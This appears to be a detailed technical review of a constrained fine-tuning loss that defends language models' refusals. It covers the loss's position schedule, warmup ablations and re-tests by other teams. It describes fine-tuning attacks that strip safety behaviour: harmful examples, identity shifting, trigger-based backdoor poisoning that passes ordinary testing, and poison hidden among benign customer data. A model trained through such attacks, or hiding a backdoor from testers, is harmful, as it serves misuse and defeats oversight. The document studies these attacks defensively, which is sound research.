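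The loss is computed only on prompts in the training data, but the refusals that matter are mostly responses to other prompts. If the data consist of database queries, for example, the loss is never computed on a refusal, so it can preserve refusals only through generalization. Smaller changes to the opening tokens of ordinary answers should mean smaller changes to the network, and therefore smaller changes to its predictions after a harmful request. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, but only measurements on unseen requests can confirm it.

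### Computing cost

Unlike the standard SFT loss, this loss needs the aligned model's probability for each training token. The most direct way to get it is to keep a frozen copy of the aligned model in memory and run it on every batch. For a model with 7 billion weights stored in 16 bits, the copy takes up about 14 gigabytes. Running it adds one forward pass, which is roughly a third of the computation in an ordinary training step, since the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass.

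A trainer can avoid most of this extra computation and memory use by calculating the aligned model's probabilities before fine-tuning. Neither the aligned model nor the training answers change during fine-tuning, so one pass over the dataset gives every probability the loss will need. In a run with 25 passes through the data, the aligned model processes the dataset once instead of 25 times, and the trainer can remove it from memory before training starts. At four bytes per probability, a dataset with a million answer tokens needs 4 megabytes of storage. A penalty on the full KL divergence would need the aligned model's probability for every vocabulary item at every position, which is tens of thousands of times as many numbers. A trainer who rewrites or reformats the answers during fine-tuning has to compute the probabilities again.

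LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, so it doesn't require a separate copy of the reference model. Switching off the added matrices restores the reference model.

Qi and colleagues ran each experiment on a single machine with four 80-gigabyte A100 or H100 GPUs. The instructions for their code list this as the minimum for training all of the model's weights with 64 examples per step. Their example commands use four GPUs with 16 examples on each for both standard and constrained SFT, so the constrained version fits on the hardware that standard SFT already needs.

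## How strong the constraint is at each position

Qi and colleagues constrain the first five tokens of a response much more strongly than the rest. The constraint strength $\beta_t$ is 0.5 at the first token, 2 at tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 from token 6 onwards. $\beta_t$ can be any positive number at each position, so someone has to choose the values and where they change.

### The published schedule

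Qi and colleagues set the schedule by hand. They say a large $\beta_t$ should keep the first few tokens close to the aligned model, while later tokens need much less restraint. Neither the preprint nor the ICLR version explains why the constraint on the first token is only a quarter as strong as on each of the next four, and neither tests a cut-off other than five tokens. The derivation from reinforcement learning doesn't justify these values, because it takes each $\beta_t$ as given.

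The first value may be weaker because a strong constraint on the first token could stop the model from ever starting its answers the way the task requires. Suppose the answers in a database task begin with "SELECT", to which the aligned model gives a probability of 0.001 at that position. To learn the format, the model has to make "SELECT" nearly certain, which means a ratio close to 1,000. By the formula, the gradient weight at that ratio is about 0.06 with a strength of 0.5, but only 0.000002 with a strength of 2. After "SELECT", the aligned model may already give the next few tokens fairly high probabilities, so a strong constraint on them would interfere less with learning the task. Testing this explanation would require a run with a strength of 2 on all five opening tokens.

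The cut-off is just as uncertain. The constraint is 20 times weaker at the sixth token than at the fifth, but a refusal such as "I apologize, but I cannot" takes at least six tokens. When Qi and colleagues started the response with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was about three quarters of what it was with 40 tokens. Most of the resistance was therefore in the first five tokens, but some came later.

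They did vary the depth of protection for another remedy, which trains the aligned model on artificial responses that begin with harmful tokens and then break off into a refusal. When these examples contained at most 5 harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell to 3.0% for attacks that supplied 5 tokens but stayed at 41.8% for attacks that supplied 40. With up to 100 harmful tokens in the examples, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. Protection extended little beyond the number of harmful tokens used in training. This result doesn't carry over directly to the constrained loss, because a fine-tuning attack has to teach the model a harmful opening, whereas these attackers supply one, but it does suggest that the loss's cut-off is worth testing separately.

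### Other ways to set the strength

As of October 2026, no published method appears to derive or learn a schedule for the strength of this loss's constraint at each position. Related work varies the strength for other purposes, or based on something other than position.

*Se-DPO* (2026) focuses on how to choose $\beta_t$, but for preference optimization rather than safety fine-tuning. It defines a token's credit as $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta$ is the uniform strength used in ordinary DPO. A token with half the usual strength has twice the credit, and its probability can move further from the reference model's. By this definition, the schedule of Qi and colleagues gives every token after the fifth 20 times the credit of each of tokens 2 to 5.

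Varying the strength across positions causes a problem for DPO that constrained SFT avoids. The optimal distribution at each position contains a normalising constant that depends on the preceding text. Preferred and rejected responses soon differ, so their constants generally don't cancel when DPO compares them. The constants do cancel in the derivation of the constrained SFT loss, because that derivation compares tokens that follow the same text.

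One might calculate a cut-off from the theory of Lyu and colleagues, in which the gradients of safety training concentrate before a position $t_c$. However, their measurements fit the theory too loosely to show where $t_c$ lies. The theory is also about the training that creates refusals, and later fine-tuning could disturb a different range of positions.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), which is not about safety, masks tokens where the model's prediction is very uncertain or already far from the starting model's. Predictions at the masked positions still became less varied, and their KL divergence from the starting model grew, which the paper attributes to gradient updates. To counter this, the paper adds an explicit KL penalty, averaged over the masked positions.

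This finding matters for constrained SFT because giving a token a gradient weight near zero is almost the same as masking it. Tokens 2 to 5 could drift in the same way while later tokens train at close to full strength.

The strength can also depend on the data. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, add a KL penalty to the ordinary training loss and set its weight at every training step from an estimate $s$ of how harmful the current batch is, on a scale from 0 to 1:

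$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\, s$$

The ordinary loss receives the remaining weight, $1-\beta$. The harm estimate comes from either a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt or a second language model that judges the answers. The paper also writes the strength as $\beta_t$, but its $t$ counts training steps, and every token in a batch gets the same weight. Basing the strength on estimated harm addresses a weakness of any fixed schedule, which constrains training on a harmless database query as strongly as on a bomb recipe. But it requires a reliable estimate of harm, which the schedule of Qi and colleagues does not.

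*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a position schedule that is constant over the first few tokens and then decays exponentially. The schedule applies to a correction of the reference model's predictions, not to the strength of the penalty.

### The same strength at every position

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with one strength for all tokens, to test whether the uneven schedule is responsible for the protection. They used three attacks and three ordinary tasks. The first attack uses the set of 100 harmful examples. The second, identity shifting, uses 100 examples that present the model as an obedient agent and always open with an affirmative phrase. The third, backdoor poisoning, mixes 100 refusals with 100 harmful answers whose prompts contain a secret trigger phrase, so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. The ordinary tasks are Samsum, SQL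 Create Context and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Utility on GSM8K is the percentage of correct answers. On the other two tasks it is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. All figures below are percentages. "Uneven" refers to the published schedule.

| Test | Aligned model | Standard SFT | 0.1 throughout | 0.5 throughout | 2 throughout | Uneven |
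|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 1.5 | 88.9 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting, ASR | 0 | 79.5 | 41.6 | 17.1 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, ASR without trigger | 1.5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Backdoor, ASR with trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Samsum, ASR | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Samsum, utility | 25.5 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
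| SQL, ASR | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| SQL, utility | 14.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K, ASR | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, utility | 25.5 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 | 37.4 |

The cleanest comparison is between the uneven schedule and a uniform strength of 0.1, because they differ only at the first five tokens. Strengthening the constraint there reduced the ASR from 86.2% to 4.6% on harmful examples, from 41.6% to 8.1% on identity shifting and from 74.4% to 10.9% on the triggered backdoor. It also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.0 points and scores on Samsum and SQL by 1.6 and 0.6 points. This is good evidence that constraining the opening tokens can prevent most of the damage from these attacks, even when the rest of the answer is almost unconstrained.

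A constraint strength of 2 at every position gave the lowest ASR on all three attacks, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, far below the aligned model's 25.5% before any fine-tuning. The training must have damaged an ability the model already had, because a constraint that only prevented learning would have left accuracy near 25.5%. Qi and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The model may have mixed its own way of working through a problem with the style of the training answers, and been unable to complete a solution in either. Scores on the other two tasks were hurt less and stayed well above their starting values.

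The run at 0.5 throughout constrains the first token as strongly as the uneven schedule does, the next four tokens less strongly and all later tokens more strongly. Its ASR was higher on every attack except the backdoor without its trigger: 7.2% against 4.6% on harmful examples, 17.1% against 8.1% on identity shifting and 24.3% against 10.9% on the triggered backdoor. Unless a stronger constraint on later tokens makes a model less safe, the uneven schedule's advantage comes from tokens 2 to 5. The gap on harmful examples amounts to about nine of the 330 test requests, and the ablation includes no measure of spread between runs, so the other two gaps are more convincing.

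On ordinary tasks, the uneven schedule has little advantage over a constant 0.5. It scored 2.6 points higher on GSM8K, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other on Samsum and SQL. GSM8K answers contain a chain of calculations, which may be why constraining later tokens lowers the score more there.

None of the runs put a weak constraint on the first five tokens and a strong one on the rest, or moved the strong constraint to five tokens in the middle of the answer. The results show that protecting the opening is effective and causes fairly little loss in fine-tuning performance, but they don't show that protecting some other part of the response would fail. It probably would, given the earlier measurements of where fine-tuning changes the model, but nobody has tested this with this loss.

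The low ASR on Samsum and SQL needs a different explanation. With a strength of 0.1 at every position, the loss is close to standard SFT and gave little protection against the harmful-examples attack. Yet the ASR after fine-tuning on Samsum was 3.9%, compared with 23.4% for standard SFT. Qi and colleagues used warmup for constrained SFT but not for the standard runs in this table, so the columns differ in warmup as well as in the loss.

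### Why the first steps need warmup

The constraint has no effect at the first training step, because every gradient weight starts at 1. Standard SFT on harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 76.4% in four steps, so the constraint has very little time to take effect.

AdamW makes the problem worse because its first update moves nearly every parameter by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. At that step, it divides each gradient by a running measure of gradient size that is based only on that same gradient. If this update made the opening token of a harmful answer ten times as likely, the gradient weight at a strength of 2 would then drop to 0.02, too late to prevent the increase.

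Warmup makes these unprotected steps smaller. If the learning rate rises linearly over 10 steps, starting at a tenth of its full value, the first step is a tenth as long, and the ten steps together cover at most the distance of 5.5 full steps instead of 10. These small steps move the ratios away from 1, so the constraint starts to act before the learning rate reaches its full value.

They tested warmup and the constraint separately and together on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the uneven schedule for constrained SFT.

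| Test | Standard SFT | Standard SFT with warmup | Constrained SFT without warmup | Constrained SFT with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting, ASR | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, ASR without trigger | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Backdoor, ASR with trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Samsum, ASR | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
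| Samsum, utility | 51.7 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| SQL, ASR | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| SQL, utility | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K, ASR | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, utility | 41.7 | 41.6 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

On harmful examples, the constraint accounts for most of the drop in ASR. It lowered ASR by about 60 points without warmup, and adding warmup lowered it by another 24.5 points. Warmup made no useful difference to standard SFT. The attack makes 25 passes through 100 examples, or about 39 steps of 64 examples, and warmup covers roughly a quarter of the run, so standard SFT still had ample time afterwards to learn the harmful answers.

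Defending against identity shifting required both warmup and the constraint. Warmup alone lowered the ASR by 34.7 points and the constraint alone by 9.9, but together they lowered it by 71.4, far more than the sum of the two. This may be because every example teaches the same kind of affirmative opening. Their gradients point in similar directions, so without warmup, a few full-sized steps could establish the opening before the constraint has any effect. For the triggered backdoor, by contrast, the constraint alone brought the ASR down to 9.7%, and adding warmup didn't lower it further.

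On Samsum, unlike in the attacks, warmup accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain from constrained SFT. Warmup alone reduced the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint without warmup left it at 23.1%. On SQL, either measure was enough by itself, and on GSM8K standard SFT had done little harm. Qi and colleagues conclude that the safety improvement comes mostly from their loss, which their figures support for the attacks but not for Samsum.

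The earlier run with a strength of 0.1 throughout used a loss that is nearly cross-entropy, and with warmup it gave almost the same results as standard SFT with warmup. Its ASR was 3.9% against 3.8% for standard SFT on Samsum, 3.3% in both cases on SQL, and 86.2% against 89.4% on harmful examples.

The warmup results also suggest that harmless data weakens refusals because of the size of the early steps, and not because of anything the task requires the model to learn. Under standard SFT, most of the damage came in the 10 steps that warmup covers. With warmup, the ASR stayed low over the hundreds of steps that followed, so the damage was not just delayed, and the model learned the tasks just as well. Harmful examples are different because they train the model to comply, so smaller early steps only delay the same result a little.

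Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. They argue that poor training settings often cause the safety problems that people blame on fine-tuning itself. They counted unsafe responses by keyword matching, which can misjudge individual answers, but the direction of the effect agrees with the warmup result.

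For a developer who trains only on trusted, ordinary data, warmup may therefore be the better first choice. On these three tasks, standard SFT with warmup had an ASR within 1 point of constrained SFT's. It also kept 1.8 points more utility on Samsum, 0.6 on SQL and 4.2 on GSM8K, and needs no reference model. The constraint is worthwhile when the data might contain an attack.

Qi and colleagues repeated the four-way test on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had first trained to recover from harmful openings. On harmful examples, standard SFT gave an ASR of 55.2% without warmup and 51.5% with it, while constrained SFT gave 9.4% and 5.2%. Against identity shifting, a low ASR again required both measures. It was 37.0% with warmup alone, 28.8% with the constraint alone and 3.0% with both. Samsum did not provide a second test of warmup's effect, because this model's ASR was only 2.1% after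 standard SFT without warmup. The Samsum finding therefore comes from a single model and one warmup length.

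## How well the loss resists harmful fine-tuning

When Qi and colleagues attacked two models by fine-tuning them on harmful data, attack success rates were 80% to 91% after standard SFT and 2% to 11% after constrained SFT. Two papers from 2026 test the loss again, each as a baseline for its own method. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) got results close to the original on the same model and data. Constrained SFT helped much less in the longer runs of *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, which mix harmful examples into an ordinary task. Two of the models trained that way gave harmful answers to about 80% of the requests in one test set.

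### The original tests

Qi and colleagues used the same three attacks as in their comparison of constraint strengths: fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, identity shifting (examples that present the model as an obedient agent) and backdoor poisoning (refusals mixed with harmful answers that follow a trigger phrase). The identity-shifting set originally had 10 examples, too few for a training batch of 64, so the researchers wrote more in the same format to reach 100. They trained for 25 passes through the data in the harmful-examples and identity-shifting attacks, but don't give the number of passes for the backdoor attack.

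They ran each attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and on Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Each fine-tuned model then answered the 330 HEx-PHI requests, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over three rounds, in percent. The standard deviation is at most 0.3 points for the aligned models and at most 2.9 points for the fine-tuned ones.

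| Attack | Llama-2, aligned | Llama-2, standard SFT | Llama-2, constrained SFT | Gemma, aligned | Gemma, standard SFT | Gemma, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 82.3 | 1.9 |

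For the harmful-examples attack on Llama-2, these percentages correspond to about 5 harmful answers before fine-tuning, 293 after standard SFT and 15 after constrained SFT. Gemma did even better. Constrained SFT on harmful examples or the backdoor data left its ASR practically unchanged, and only identity shifting clearly raised it.

The backdoor rows show why testing the finished model is not enough. After standard SFT on the backdoor data, Gemma had an ASR of 2.0% on ordinary harmful requests, almost the same as the untouched model, but 82.3% when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably have approved it. A protective loss acts during training, so it can help even if nobody knows the trigger.

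Warmup accounts for part of the difference between the standard and constrained columns, because only the constrained runs used it. In the separate warmup test on Llama-2, it mattered most for identity shifting. Qi and colleagues did not repeat that test on Gemma, so the share of Gemma's improvement that comes from the constraint is unknown.

Gemma's lower learning rate may also have helped. Smaller steps give the gradient weights more time to fall before the opening tokens have changed much, which is what warmup is meant to do. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

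It is unclear whether each of the three rounds repeated the training or only the sampling of answers. The models that were not fine-tuned also have a standard deviation, so at least some of the variation comes from sampling. Except in the row without the trigger, the differences between standard and constrained SFT are many times larger than the standard deviations.

These runs were short. With 100 examples and a batch size of 64, each pass takes two steps, so 25 passes take 50 steps. Standard SFT had already raised Llama-2's ASR to 87.9% after six steps, so constrained SFT kept the ASR low for about eight times as long as standard SFT needed to remove most refusals. This is a substantial delay, but the gradient weight never reaches zero, so the ASR might still rise over 500 or 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues report the ASR of constrained SFT only at the end of training.

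### Combining the loss with recovery training

Qi and colleagues' other remedy is recovery training, which trains the model to break off a harmful response. Because the constrained loss is meant to keep the model from learning harmful openings and recovery training is meant to make such openings less dangerous, the two might work better together than either does alone.

Qi and colleagues tested the loss's resistance to harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the table, only the constrained runs use warmup, and all figures are attack success rates in percent.

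| Attack | Standard SFT | Recovery training, then standard SFT | Constrained SFT | Recovery training, then constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 7.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 | 12.7 |

Recovery training alone made the model somewhat more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, but standard SFT still removed most of its refusals. Adding recovery training to constrained SFT helped against identity shifting. The combination scored slightly worse than constrained SFT alone on harmful examples, by about two answers out of 330, and on the triggered backdoor, by about six. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Qi and colleagues conclude only that the combination was not consistently better.

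The published constraint schedule is a possible explanation. Recovery training changes what the model does after up to 100 harmful tokens, but the constraint is very weak from the sixth token on. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore remove most of the recovery behaviour almost as quickly as it would without the constraint. A schedule that constrains later tokens more strongly might preserve more of this behaviour but make the task harder to learn.

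### A close repeat of the harmful-examples test

An and colleagues repeated the harmful-examples attack under nearly the same conditions. They fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights for 25 passes over the same 100 examples, with the same learning rate and published schedule of constraint strengths. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and ran the test with and without a 10-step warmup.

| Training | Qi and colleagues, ASR (%) | An and colleagues, ASR (%) |
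|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| Standard SFT with warmup | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Constrained SFT | 29.1 | 25.2 |
| Constrained SFT with warmup | 4.6 | 6.1 |

The results agree well in all four rows, so a separate team has confirmed both the main result and the importance of warmup for this attack.

An and colleagues write in their appendix that warmup made constrained SFT considerably more harmful, but the accompanying table shows the ASR falling from 25.2% to 6.1% with warmup. The table is more credible because it matches the earlier experiment. This affects how to read the rest of the paper, since An and colleagues left warmup out of most experiments to approximate the worst an attacker could do. A company that chooses the loss normally chooses the learning-rate schedule too, so it can include warmup in the defence.

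An and colleagues also tested two newer models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a second source of harmful data, BeaverTails, which is a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They trained on the unsafe answers from its 30,000-example version, then measured the ASR on 700 harmful BeaverTails requests. Only the Gemma-3 runs used warmup. The figures are ASRs in percent.

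| Model | 100 harmful examples, standard SFT | 100 harmful examples, constrained SFT | BeaverTails, standard SFT | BeaverTails, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8 | 25.2 | 62.5 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5 | 10.1 | 64.5 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.1 | 21.5 | 63.6 | 46.4 |

On the small dataset, constrained SFT removed 71% to 89% of the ASR that standard SFT produced. However, An and colleagues reduced the runs on the newer models to three passes, or about six steps, so those runs show only that the loss slows the earliest damage in these models.

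On BeaverTails, the constraint removed only 26% to 40% of the ASR. This set has far more unsafe answers than the 100 examples in the smaller set, so training took many more steps, and the protection may have weakened along the way. But the requests and the style of the training answers also differed. An and colleagues don't report the models' ASR on the BeaverTails requests before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining ASR may have already been there. Their own method had an ASR of 8.8% to 17.0% on this test, well below that of constrained SFT.

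### Harmful examples mixed into an ordinary task

A customer who wants to remove a model's refusals through a company's fine-tuning service might hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* simulates this by mixing 4,500 examples of a normal task with 500 examples from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, for a poison ratio of 10%. The normal task is GSM8K, SST-2 (deciding whether a film review is positive) or AG News (sorting news items by topic). Training used LoRA for three passes over the data, with two examples per step and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

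The paper measures the ASR on three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B model classifies the answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives ASRs in percent for HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

| Model and task | HarmBench, aligned | HarmBench, standard SFT | HarmBench, constrained SFT | StrongREJECT, aligned | StrongREJECT, standard SFT | StrongREJECT, constrained SFT |
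|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 1.6 | 71.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 1.6 | 92.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 1.6 | 83.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News, 5% harmful | 7.0 | 93.0 | 42.0 | 1.6 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.3 | 81.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 16.0 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 8.0 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
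| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 89.5 | 26.5 |

Constrained SFT had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than standard SFT in every run, by 8.5 to 51 points on HarmBench. It also did better than a simpler way of staying close to the aligned model, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary at every response position. After fine-tuning on AG News at the 10% poison ratio, Qwen2.5-7B had a HarmBench ASR of 45.5% with constrained SFT and 73.0% with the KL penalty. But every constrained model answered many more harmful requests than the aligned model it started from.

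After constrained SFT, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 80.0% on HarmBench, much closer to the 94.5% of standard SFT than to the 7.0% of the untouched model. This contradicts the claim in the accompanying text that constrained SFT "maintains safety on all the datasets". The claim is closer to true on StrongREJECT, but even there the ASR rose from 1.6% to between 10.9% and 16.9%.

Halving the poison ratio on AG News lowered the constrained model's attack success rate by only 3.5 points on HarmBench and 4.5 on StrongREJECT. With no harmful examples, the rate on HarmBench was 7.5%, so nearly all of the increase comes from the first 250 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000.

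Constrained SFT left ASRs between 18.5% and 38.4% on JailbreakBench across the runs in the table. These scores are worse than they look, because no model in the paper scores above 57.5% on this benchmark, including models that answer more than 90% of the requests in the other two. An ASR of 20% on JailbreakBench is therefore about a third of what a model without safeguards would score.

### Possible reasons for the gap

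With constrained SFT, Llama-2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.6% after the harmful-examples attack. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports ASRs of 34.5% to 80.0% on HarmBench in its own runs of constrained SFT. The two experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison to explain the gap, but some explanations have more support than others.

Training for three passes through 5,000 examples, two at a time, takes 7,500 steps, 150 times as many as the 50 in the original attack. The timings in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* confirm this count, since the total time for standard SFT divided by the time per step is about 7,560.

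In the longer runs on mixed datasets, the model processed a harmful example 1,500 times at a 10% poison ratio, compared with 2,500 times in the original attack (100 examples, 25 passes). But the longer runs used much smaller batches. If the examples are in random order, about 19% of two-example batches contain at least one harmful example, so roughly 1,400 separate updates push the model towards a harmful answer. AdamW largely ignores the overall size of a gradient, so many small batches can move the weights much further than a few large ones.

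The formula for the loss also suggests that enough training would overcome the protection. In the earlier simplified calculation, at the published strength of 0.5, a first token that starts with a probability of 0.001 takes about five times as long to become nearly certain as under standard SFT. The next four tokens have a strength of 2 and change much more slowly, but after a compliant first word they may already be fairly likely and need little change. The calculation is too crude to predict when refusals fail, since most survived the original attack even though it lasted more than five times as long as standard SFT needed. Still, a delay that is long enough to withstand 50 training steps could be far too short for 7,500.

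An and colleagues' BeaverTails results are consistent with this, since protection was weaker there with a much larger harmful dataset. But training length cannot be the only factor, because the runs on GSM8K and SST-2 had the same number of steps, yet Qwen2.5-7B ended with an ASR of 80.0% after one and 45.5% after the other.

**LoRA.** *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* uses LoRA, while An and colleagues trained all the weights in their main experiments. They also ran one test with LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ASR on HEx-PHI was 76.3% after standard SFT and 4.6% after constrained SFT, so the loss can work with LoRA. They used a rank of 256, compared with 8 in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, which means 32 times as many trained values for the same layers. A smaller rank gives training fewer ways to change the model, so it seems unlikely to explain weaker protection, though nobody has compared the two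 ranks with this loss.

Newer models might depend less on their opening tokens, but the loss has a large effect at first on Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in both re-tests. In the six-step attack, constrained SFT reduced its attack success rate from 95.1% to 21.5%. The choice of model still matters to some degree. After the same training on GSM8K, the HarmBench score was 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 42.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

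After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the same constrained Qwen2.5-7B model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 80.0% on HarmBench and 10.9% on StrongREJECT. The training and the judge were identical, so the 69-point difference comes from the test requests. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* doesn't include HEx-PHI, the set used for the original figures, so we can't tell whether a score on it would have been closer to 10.9% or to 80.0%.

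Differences of this kind exist even without fine-tuning. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) compared seven defences against harmful fine-tuning, though not constrained SFT. They tested models on 700 BeaverTails requests and counted an answer as harmful if the Beaver-Dam-7B classifier gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 55.3% of requests before any fine-tuning, and two Qwen3.5 models scored about 43%. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, the same Llama model scored 9.5% on HarmBench and 0.3% on StrongREJECT. If a defence left this model with an ASR of 50%, that would be much worse than its starting score on HarmBench but slightly better than its starting score on Entesari and Fazlyab's test.

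Qi and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if GPT-4-Turbo gives it the highest harm score, while Llama-Guard-3-8B labels each answer safe or unsafe. An answer that partly serves a harmful request could therefore be counted as harmful under Llama-Guard but not under GPT-4-Turbo. If constrained SFT leaves many models half-compliant, it would look better in the original paper than under Llama-Guard.

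The judge alone probably does not account for a gap of this size. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* rescored the untouched Llama-3.1-8B and four defended versions with Beaver-Dam-7B. The ASR rose in some cases and fell in others, by at most 12 points on any benchmark. None of these models used constrained SFT, and all already had low scores, so the check doesn't cover half-compliant models. But Beaver-Dam-7B does not always produce a high ASR, since it gave the untouched Llama-3.1-8B 5.0% on HarmBench. The high scores that Entesari and Fazlyab found with the same classifier therefore have more to do with the BeaverTails requests, or possibly with the threshold of 0.4.

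*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* does not state which constraint strengths its constrained runs used or whether they used warmup. Both settings greatly changed the result in the original harmful-examples attack.

In the GSM8K run on Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR on HarmBench was 80.0%, while accuracy on GSM8K was no better than before fine-tuning. A poorly chosen constraint strength alone doesn't seem to explain both results. If the constraint had been too weak, the model should have learned the mathematics task about as well as with standard SFT, and if it had been too strong, the ASR should have stayed low. The outcome is also strange because the data contained nine times as many mathematics problems as harmful examples. It may reflect a problem with how this baseline was set up.

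Both re-tests come from papers that propose a competing method, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines. This is less of a concern for An and colleagues' results on the harmful-examples attack, because they state the settings and closely reproduce the original figures. The results in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* are weaker evidence of how well constrained SFT can perform at its best.

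Of these explanations, the length of training best fits how the loss works, and the choice of test requests has the clearest direct evidence. A more decisive experiment would train one model on a mixed dataset with the published strengths and warmup, and regularly record its ASR on HEx-PHI and HarmBench. If the ASR started low and rose steadily, the company running the service would know roughly how many steps it could allow before refusals weakened.

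### The assumption about opening tokens

The defence assumes that fine-tuning can make the model harmful only by changing the opening tokens of its responses, but An and colleagues found forms of fine-tuning for which this is false.

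## What benign customization loses

A company that trains with the constrained loss applies it to every customer, and most customers bring harmless data. The loss slows learning at the start of an answer whether or not the answer is harmful, so these customers' models may learn their tasks less well. In the tests so far, the constraint has removed anywhere from none to all of the benefit of fine-tuning, depending on the model and the task.

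### Scores in the original study

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT for three passes over each ordinary task. Utility is a percentage, measured as ROUGE-1 for Samsum and SQL Create Context and as accuracy for GSM8K. The last column is the number of points lost to the constraint divided by the number gained from standard SFT.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Standard SFT | Constrained SFT | Share of gain lost |
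|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 6% |
| Llama-2, SQL | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 1% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 27% |
| Gemma, Samsum | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 | none |
| Gemma, SQL | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 5% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | none |

Qi and colleagues describe the result as "comparable utility". That is fair for Gemma, whose small leads on Samsum and GSM8K are within the variation between rounds, and for Llama-2 on Samsum and SQL, at least by ROUGE-1. It is too generous for Llama-2 on GSM8K, where standard fine-tuning raised the score by 16 points and the constrained loss raised it by 12.

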